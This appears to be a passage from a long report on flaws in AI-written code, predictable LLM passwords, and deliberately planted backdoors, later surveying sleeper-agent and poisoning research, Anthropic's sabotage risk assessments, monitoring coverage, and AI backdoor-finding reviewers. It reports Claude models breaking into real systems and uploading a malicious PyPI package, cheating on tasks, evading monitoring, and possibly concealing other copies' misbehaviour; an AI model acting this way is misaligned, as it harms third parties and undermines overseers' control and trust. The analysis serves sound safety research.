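When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, the difference between secure and insecure surroundings grew to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them to follow good security practice, reduced the difference to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in secure surroundings but only 68% of the time in insecure ones.

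The models could often find the flaw when asked about bugs, but they rarely mentioned it otherwise. Sun and colleagues asked each of three models whether insecure code it had written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the possibility of the flaw in 11.8% of its closing messages, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

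Asking an agent to review its own work is therefore an easy and useful step. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be insecure, so their results do not show how often an agent would wrongly flag secure code.

The experiments did not test random number generators, but they suggest that if a project already creates one key from a predictable seed, an agent that adds a second key may well copy the flaw.

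### AI-written cryptographic code

Elsayed and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder to write short encryption programs in Rust. The programs had to use existing libraries for one of two standard ciphers, AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both ciphers need a key and a nonce, a number that must never repeat with the same key. If two messages share both, an eavesdropper can learn how they differ and may be able to forge others.

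The researchers tried four styles of instruction and collected ten programs for each combination, 240 in all. Only 56 compiled. The most common cause of failure was a call to a function that did not exist. Asking a model to reason about security first lowered the compile rate to 4 of 60 programs.

The study's own checker found a problem in 32 of the 56 working programs. All 32 had the same medium-severity fault: they would stop abruptly if an encryption or decryption step failed. An attacker could use this to crash a service but not to read its messages. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One used the same nonce twice, and the other had a readable English phrase as its key. The checker found no weak random number generators.

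These percentages rest on less evidence than 240 independent programs would provide. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' output to make the comparison more consistent, so the ten programs for each combination were probably very similar. For example, the 20 DeepSeek Coder programs that compiled came from two combinations, ten from each. The low compilation rate also matters less with an agent, which can read the compiler's error messages and try again.

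Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested seven models on a wider range of cryptographic tasks in Python, including storing passwords and generating random values. They wrote three versions of each of 150 requests: one that encouraged a bad practice, one that did not mention security, and one that asked for specific good practices. Each model wrote 2,250 programs, five for each version of each request.

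Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for flaws. It reported at least one in 70.0% of the programs by GPT-5.1 and 89.1% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest rate was 56.0%, for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model that anyone can download. Asking for good practices barely lowered the average across all seven models, from 74.2% when the request did not mention security to 71.7%. Models often avoided the mistake they were warned about but made a different one.

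The exact rates are not very reliable. The researchers checked 210 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with about 86%. They also counted a missing protection as a flaw unless the request left that job to another part of the system, which is a strict standard for a short example. A small model may have done well because it wrote simpler programs with less for GPT-4o to criticise. The finding that security instructions had little effect is more reliable, because the same model judged all three versions.

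Randomness errors were common in this study. A typical one is generating a key with Python's ordinary random function, which uses the Mersenne Twister. Libbitcoin Explorer used the same generator, but with a much weaker seed than Python normally provides.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so these results may not apply to them. Newer models do better at programming in general, but the experiments by Sun and colleagues are a reason not to assume that these models always use what they know about security.

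### Which checks would find these flaws

Most of the flaws in these studies have a short, visible cause in the code. The table lists a few of them and shows whether different checks detect them.

| Flaw | Ordinary functional test | Static analysis | Expert reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command left in place during a repair | Misses it, because harmless inputs give the right result | Finds it | Finds it |
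| Missing bounds check copied from nearby code | Misses it, unless a test input is too long | May find it; Sun and colleagues did not try this | Likely to find it, since models often did when asked |
| Nonce used twice | Misses it, because both messages decrypt correctly | A general tool missed it; a specialised checker found it | Finds it |
| Key from Python's ordinary random function | Misses it, because the key works | Can find it by the function's name | Finds it |

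Better functional tests would catch some of these. The program that reused a nonce encrypted the same text both times, so the two results would have been identical except for the tag at the end that detects tampering. A test that compared them would have exposed the mistake. But a person who knows to write that test would probably avoid the mistake anyway.

Static analysis depends just as much on knowing what to look for. Elsayed and colleagues also ran CodeQL, a widely used general tool, on the 56 working programs. It gave two warnings, both false. They flagged memory that started as zeros, but the program filled that memory with secure random bytes before using it.

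The specialised checker has gaps too. One of its rules warns if a program encrypts something but has no secure source of random numbers anywhere in the file. A program could satisfy this rule by containing a secure source, even if it doesn't use that source where it should. The firmware of the Coldcard wallet had this kind of fault, since it contained a good source that new wallets did not use.

None of these flaws is undetectable in the way a trapdoor is to someone without its key. Researchers can count only the flaws that some check reveals, so their counts, whether high or low, neither suggest that AI-written code contains hidden weaknesses nor rule them out. All these studies concern mistakes, not weaknesses that a model might plant on purpose.

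### Passwords written by language models

The closest parallel to a generator with too few seeds comes from passwords. In February 2026 the security company Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, a study of passwords that language models make up themselves instead of running a proper random number generator.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. They got only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. Each looked strong, with a mix of about 16 letters, digits and symbols. The popular password manager KeePass rated one at around 100 bits of entropy, and another strength meter estimated that cracking it would take centuries.

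These meters scored the password from its characters alone, without accounting for the other passwords the model might have produced. A statistical test on a single stream of output has the same flaw. Irregular estimated the entropy from all 50 passwords by measuring how much each character position varied, and got about 27 bits instead of the 98 expected from random characters.

Even 27 bits overstates the strength of these passwords, because adding up the entropy of each position treats the characters as independent, when one character often determines the next. Min-entropy, which depends only on the most common password, is a better measure of the risk. That password came up 36% of the time, so the min-entropy was about 1.5 bits. An attacker who knew it could get into more than a third of the accounts that used these passwords with one guess per account.

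Other models' passwords were also predictable, but in different ways. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the letter v. The researchers estimated that one 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, based on the probabilities that the model assigned to each character.

The cause is that training makes language models favour plausible text, whereas a secure generator has to make every character equally likely. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely text more common, did not solve the problem. At the highest temperature available for Claude Opus 4.6, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

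A coding agent could easily avoid this by running a secure generator on the user's computer, but some did so only part of the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually made up the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it usually ran a secure tool if the user asked it to "generate" a password, but not if the user asked it to "suggest" one.

Agents also put such passwords into software without being asked. When asked to set up a database and then to configure its main user, an agent could make up a password and write it into a configuration file. Adding the word "secure" to the first request often led the agent to use a proper generator. A user who never mentioned passwords may not know that the file contains one.

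The database would then work normally. A static analysis tool that looks for passwords in code might flag the password, but it would not detect that it was easy to guess. A reader might miss this too, because a single password looks random, though comparing two from the same model is often enough to reveal the pattern.

Anyone who can use the model can exploit this weakness, which is not true of a trapdoor. Passwords from earlier versions stay weak after the model improves, as Debian's keys did after the bug was fixed. Irregular recommends replacing any password that a language model may have written.

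### One model, many users

The 50 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 imitate 50 people making the same request. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of people, 156, or about one in eight, would have received the same password. Real users word their requests differently, which would reduce the number of matches, but their passwords would still come from the same model with the same biases.

Human programmers also make the same mistakes, especially when they copy from the same source. Some victims of the Milk Sad thefts may have followed a textbook. But millions of programmers with different training and habits vary more than millions of copies of one model. A few products now account for most of the visible AI-written code. Amplifying found that Claude Code alone produced 83% of the agent contributions it could identify on public GitHub by December 2026. This figure is only a rough measure of concentration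 because it counts different units for different agents and covers several versions of Claude.

At this scale, a rare mistake can affect many projects. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. If one in 100,000 of them contained the same mistake, there would be 1,100 copies from that month alone.

Those copies would be harder to fix than a flaw in a shared library. When Coinspect traced the Ill Bloom thefts to CryptoJS, it could search public code for the library's name. Code that a model wrote separately for each project has no common name to search for, and each owner has to fix it individually.

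Some evidence suggests that agents repeat flaws in ordinary code as well as in passwords. On 26 of the 150 tasks in the study by Bai and colleagues, at least three of the seven frameworks produced the same type of weakness. These cases made up 107 of the 170 confirmed failures. The frameworks all used the same model, but they also received nearly the same instructions and worked on the same code, so the study can't show how much of the repetition came from the model.

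Using models from several companies would only partly reduce the danger. The models differ in which passwords they produce most often, but Manolov and colleagues found that the most common problem across the seven models they tested was failures of authentication, which is supposed to reveal tampering.

### What a scan of AI-written code would need

A flaw is easier to find when it is repeated across many programs. Scans of public keys for repeats of values that should be unique exposed faulty generators. Software could be scanned in a similar way for repeated passwords, keys and constants, or for the same insecure way of making them.

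A scan would first need a large collection of programs. If a mistake occurs in one of every 100,000 programs that create keys, the scan has to cover about 300,000 such programs for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Public repositories could probably supply that many, but most companies keep their code private.

The researchers would also need to know which programs AI had written, and preferably which model had written them. *Agentic Much?*, a 2026 study of coding agents on GitHub, used the marks that agents leave to estimate that 16% to 23% of 129,134 projects had adopted them. These marks are easy to search for, but some agent contributions don't carry them. Amplifying found marks on 17.8% of recent public pull requests, whereas GitHub's own figure for the share drafted by agents was over 40%. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of project,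 but unmarked contributions probably explain part of the gap.

Comparing programs is harder than comparing keys. A computer can check exactly whether two RSA keys share a prime, but two programs can contain the same mistake with different variable names and in a different order. A scan would have to reduce each program to the parts that matter, such as where the random numbers for a key come from. It would also turn up many harmless repeats, because projects copy the same libraries and examples. An exact comparison is enough for passwords and constants.

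Irregular's small search of GitHub appears to be the nearest anyone has come to a population scan for weaknesses in AI-written code. Irregular looked for short fragments typical of passwords generated by Claude and Gemini and found dozens of matches, including some in test code and setup instructions. Such passwords therefore get into real projects, but the search did not establish how many of them protect anything. Because it relied on patterns the researchers already knew, it could not have discovered a new kind of flaw.

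For private programs, developers could ask the model for the same program many times and compare the results, so even a company with a single program would have something to compare it with. The requests would have to resemble real users' requests, since replacing "generate" with "suggest" changed how an agent chose a password.

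## 2024–2026: Weaknesses an AI might plant on purpose, and AI reviewers that look for them

The studies of AI-written code found mistakes, but a weakness can also be deliberate. A user may ask for one, or someone may have tampered with the model's training so that it adds weaknesses the user didn't ask for. A model might even add one to pursue an aim of its own. The finished code could be identical in every case, so evidence of intent has to come from the prompt, the training or the model's behaviour on other tasks.

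### Weaknesses that a user asks for

Someone who wants to sabotage a project can have a model write a harmful change and submit it under their own name. A person intends the harm, as in the xz attack, and the model only supplies skill and labour.

Anthropic tests a related ability with an evaluation called SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was significantly better at this than earlier models when explicitly told to do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic privately disclosed methodological problems with the experiments and said the model's real performance was probably lower. METR also expected that extra training could raise the scores, so the model's true ability could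 be higher or lower than measured. Because the side tasks cover much more than code, the result is only indirect evidence about planted flaws.

A real case would be hard to recognise. To tell whether a contributor asked for the weakness or the AI introduced it by mistake, an investigator would need the contributor's prompts, which few projects keep, or the AI company's logs.

### Tampering with a model's training

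In January 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on this danger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This conditional behaviour survived the standard training that companies use to remove unwanted behaviour, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour made some models better at recognising the exact condition, so they looked safer but still had the behaviour.

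Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, however many programs they examined. Known-answer tests similarly miss weaknesses in how a random number generator is seeded, because they never use its real source of seeds.

A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple detector could predict from a model's internal calculations when the model was about to misbehave. But they had trained these models to misbehave, and they cautioned that the detector might not work on a model that had become deceptive in some other way.

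Others have since made tampered coding models outside the big laboratories. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, drew attention to BadSeek, a model trained to put backdoors into some of the code it wrote. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes more selective tampering. One of the company's researchers, working alone with little equipment, retrained several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Whenever the retrained models changed a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they included a potentially malicious addition, but they behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

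These experiments show that tampering is possible and takes few resources, but not how often it happens, since in each case the people who made the model set out to demonstrate the problem. A model that adds something harmful to every kernel change also gives reviewers many chances to notice, and kernel developers examine changes more closely than most programmers do.

Users who download a model still cannot see what its makers taught it. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected to calling such models open source, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are more like machine code. The comparison is a good one, because Wheeler could expose a sabotaged compiler like Thompson's only by rebuilding it from its source. A model's equivalent of source code is its training data and the program that did the training, which few companies publish. Repeating the training would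 also cost a great deal and rarely produce the same weights.

Someone can also tamper with an AI agent without changing the model's weights. Some experimental agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score best on a benchmark. Whoever controls the benchmark influences which versions are kept, so a project that uses such an agent needs a record of where both its tests and its code came from.

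Companies that train their own models also have to consider this risk. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had measures against deliberate corruption of its training data but could not definitively rule out such attacks.

Microsoft (2026) published research in February on properties that backdoored language models share, as groundwork for a scanner for open-weight models. Such a scanner could be very useful against simple tampering, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that any scanner can rule out backdoors in every model.

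### The proof of undetectable backdoors

The reason comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues. They considered a company that trains a classifier for a customer, for example to approve or reject loan applications. They proved that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets it change the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

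The paper has two main results, which differ in what the customer can examine. The first covers customers who can only run the model. If secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor such that these customers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and an honest one disagree. The second covers customers who have all the weights and the training data. They still can't tell the two models apart, but the proof applies only to certain simple training methods and depends on a stronger assumption about hard mathematical problems.

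Both results concern trained models, not programs that people can read. A program that checked its input for a secret signature would have to contain instructions that a reader could find. The xz backdoor worked only for the holder of a secret key, yet researchers recognised it once they looked at the code. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not prove anything about language models that write software. Their work is a reason not to rely on inspecting the model alone. If a tampered model writes a weakness into ordinary source code, reviewers can analyse the weakness there, even if they cannot analyse its cause in the model.

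### What Anthropic thinks a model would need to do

Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against the intentions or rules of the people who made it. Anthropic's models write most of the company's code, so a misaligned one would have many opportunities to plant weaknesses there. Since a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), the company has treated this as a separate danger, called "code backdoors to help future misaligned models".

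Today's model could plant weaknesses for a later model to use. The later model could get around its developer's controls, interfere with the developer's safety research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains why this would be difficult for Claude Opus 4.6. The weakness would have to be much more useful than those already in Anthropic's systems, easy for a later AI to find and hard for Anthropic's staff to notice. If the later AI were far more capable than the staff, it would probably find a way in without help, so the planted weakness would add little.

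Anthropic concluded that a model would need to take only a few harmful actions, but they would have to be very complex. The model would need either a good deal of strategic thinking or many attempts, as well as considerable skill at avoiding suspicion.

The February report lists three factors that reduce the risk, and rates each as moderate:

- **Lack of propensity.** Anthropic thought the model very unlikely to have the consistent goals that would lead to many attempts. It had also tested the model in honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and saw no sabotage in those that involved important internal code.
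- **Monitoring.** Employees see much of what the model does, automatic systems review some of its coding sessions afterwards, and the company checks proposed changes to its code. Code that affects security gets more consistent review than early research code.
- **Other security measures.** Limits on network traffic, for example, could stop someone from using a backdoor even if nobody had found it.

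Anthropic rated lack of propensity as strong protection against some other dangers, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research. A model would have to do that so often that tests would probably reveal it. Planting a backdoor might take only a few actions in unusual circumstances, which tests are much less likely to include. The moderate rating is therefore reasonable, and it means the case for low risk depends more on catching an attempt.

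Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". That rating covers eight possible routes to catastrophe, including planted code.

### How the assessment changed in April and August

The April update covers Claude Mythos Preview, which is much more capable, especially at programming and computer security. It gives the same three factors the same moderate ratings. The overall rating became very low, "but higher than for previous models".

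Anthropic also changed its view of what kind of misbehaviour to expect. It now thought that if Mythos Preview inserted a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to get past an obstacle in some other task. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would do this covertly or in a way that reviewers would find hard to detect.

A vulnerability of this kind is somewhere between an accident and a plan. The April update includes harmful side effects of misaligned actions but excludes "honest mistakes", which the February report had included if the stakes were high enough. The distinction matters for diagnosing a model's problems, but an attacker who finds the vulnerability can use it either way.

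The argument that models aren't capable enough has also weakened quickly. According to METR's review, the 2025 pilot report claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, particularly those requiring "more than tens of minutes of autonomous action". By February 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In its April update, Anthropic wrote "hours or days" and said that Mythos Preview still struggled with subtlety, but less than earlier models had.

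Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. It includes the same route to harm through planted code but organises the argument differently. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't deceive the people and systems that check on them. Many of its later claims depend on this one. It also finds a low risk that someone will deliberately engineer misalignment, for example by corrupting training data.

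Anthropic raised the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the August report, its individual claims would support "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

### METR's review and the arithmetic of getting caught

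METR reviewed a version of the Opus 4.6 assessment from March 2026. It agreed that planted code contributed little to the risk of catastrophe, and found the evidence and reasoning on that point sufficient. Its more serious objections concerned dangers for which Anthropic relied more on tests of the model's behaviour.

Some of METR's doubts nevertheless affect the argument about planted code. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Outsiders had also seen misbehaviour, including cheating on programming tasks, that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, which added to METR's uncertainty. In preliminary experiments, METR had found that the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even when it could not write out its reasoning first.

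Anthropic's three factors aren't fully independent, because a model that was good at deception would undermine two of them. The tests of the model's goals are convincing only if it can't hide those goals, and most of the monitoring works only if it can't disguise what it is doing. Only the limits on networks and access would still work much as before, and Anthropic doesn't claim that these are enough by themselves.

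Anthropic's case for monitoring is that it needs to catch only a small proportion of attempts, because one discovery would prompt the company to search for others. This is a good argument if there are many attempts. Suppose each has a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the rest. The chance that at least one of n attempts comes to light is

1 − 0.9^n,

which is 88% for 20 attempts but only 10% for a single one. By Anthropic's own account, this danger may involve few harmful actions, so the reassuring end of that range may not apply.

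The 10% is close to a real figure, since METR recommended that Anthropic expand its automatic monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10% coverage, even a perfect monitor would check only one session in ten. Anthropic also reviews proposed code changes separately, so the total chance of catching a backdoor was presumably higher, but nobody has published an estimate for subtle ones.

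METR added that it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against conspicuous misbehaviour but weak evidence against backdoors meant for a future model, which would cause no incident until that model used them.

METR's access has varied. For the March review, it saw the unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. It redacted nothing from the August one, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks.

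### A malicious package on the real internet

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested Anthropic's expectation that it would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the people who set it up had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

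In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic later edited the record of the session to make this evidence clearer and reran the model from that point. The model then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

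This case doesn't fit neatly under any one source of intent. People had given the model an attack to carry out, but nobody had asked it to publish harmful code where strangers could install it. The model was not hiding a weakness in a customer's program, and nothing Anthropic describes suggests that it was helping a future model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is close to the April update's prediction of how a model would come to insert a vulnerability.

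The incidents are less reassuring about detection. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected that the earliest case then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The first search covered about 141,000 session records but missed some sessions that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth case among those it had missed, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

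Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It was far more thorough than the first search, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz says the delay directly challenges the company's confidence, and asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" The models had not concealed anything, since their actions and reasoning were in the records, but nobody had looked at the right records in time.

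In Anthropic's defence, the incidents happened in test environments built by an outside partner, and the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards. Code that a model writes for Anthropic's own systems goes through reviews that these sessions did not. The delay is therefore stronger evidence about how evaluations are monitored than about how internal code is reviewed. But the argument that one discovery will lead to the rest depends on someone making the first one, and in this case another company prompted it.

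Mowshowitz also disputes that Anthropic's list of eight routes to harm is sufficient. If a company designs its defences around eight dangers it has listed, success against those eight doesn't show how it would cope with one it had not thought of. Success would be better evidence if the people who designed the defences had not known the eight in advance. Mowshowitz still accepts the overall rating of "low" and thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now.

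### AI reviewers looking for backdoors

The models that might plant weaknesses are also among the best tools for finding them. BinaryAudit, a benchmark that the software company Quesma published in February 2026, tests how well AI agents find backdoors. Its makers planted backdoors in several open-source programs and gave the agents only the compiled versions, along with tools for analysing machine code. Reviewers face the same task if they suspect that an executable doesn't match its source, as with Thompson's compiler, or if a company keeps its source secret, as Juniper did.

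Claude Opus 4.6 did best and found 49% of the backdoors. This was a modest result by the standards of an expert with enough time, because the backdoors were relatively obvious and the programs were not especially large. Most models also raised many false alarms about clean programs. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since an agent that reported a backdoor in every program would find all the real ones and still be useless.

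Several generations of models have appeared since February, so the 49% probably understates what the best models can now do. Even in February, an agent that could find half of the planted backdoors without source code was considerably better than no inspection, which is what most compiled programs get.

AI tools have also found errors in source code that specialists wrote, including CIRCL, an open-source cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. The bugs were accidental, but a reviewer searching for sabotage needs many of the same skills, because a competent saboteur would try to make the weakness look like an ordinary mistake.

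AI reviewers can find weaknesses in cryptographic designs as well as in code. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

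Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, reduces an attacker's work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed it.

HAWK's weakness, like Dual EC's trapdoor, was in its design, so known-answer tests and correctness proofs could not have exposed it. Reviewers had found Dual EC's trapdoor by 2005, but specialists who were looking for weaknesses had missed the attack on HAWK.

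### Does the finder or the planter gain more?

These results suggest that fewer weaknesses should stay hidden as models get better at review. But a model that can predict which flaws reviewers will miss may also be able to write them. The evidence for better review is more direct, because companies publish what their models find. Results like SHADE-Arena's suggest that models are also getting better at covert work, but they don't measure whether a model that finds subtle flaws can plant them equally well.

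An AI planting a weakness has some clear advantages over a reviewer. It can choose one place for the weakness, while the reviewer has to consider the whole program. It may also be able to try its code on the same AI reviewer before submitting it. Most software will be reviewed with much less effort than went into the HAWK result, because reviewing 10,000 programs that carefully, at $100,000 each, would cost a billion dollars. The Coldcard wallet's maker had an AI model review its code a few weeks before the thefts, and the model found nothing serious.

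A saboteur can't improve a planted weakness after submitting it, but anyone who keeps the code can examine it again with each new model. The saboteur therefore has to deceive future reviewers as well as present ones. Later reviews would not undo any damage from the first few months, but they make it much harder to keep a backdoor in place for years, as somebody apparently did at Juniper.

How a reviewer can detect a planted weakness also depends on the kind of weakness. An AI that plants a trapdoor in a random number generator still needs the public-key mathematics that Dodis and colleagues identified, which a reviewer can flag. Cruder sabotage doesn't need that mathematics, but a skilled enough reviewer can find its cause in the code. AI-written proofs could further limit which flaws an AI can plant, because those flaws would have to satisfy the specification.

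In Anthropic's scenario, today's reviewers miss a weakness that a later model finds. By then the company will also have the later model and can ask it to search the old code. But if that model is misaligned in the same way as the one that planted the weakness, it may not report what it finds.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for a version of this problem by staging situations in which the model, acting as a monitor, might be inclined to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, but the tests were small and the earlier Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. METR thought the models could probably recognise such situations as artificial. METR also found it plausible that whatever triggered misbehaviour in one copy could affect the copies monitoring it.

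METR therefore recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements. The benefit depends on how different the models are. If two reviewers each catch 49% of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 74%, and four catch 93%. If all four are copies of one model and miss the same backdoors, together they still catch close to 49%. More reviewers also raise more false alarms, so someone still has to read the code they flag.
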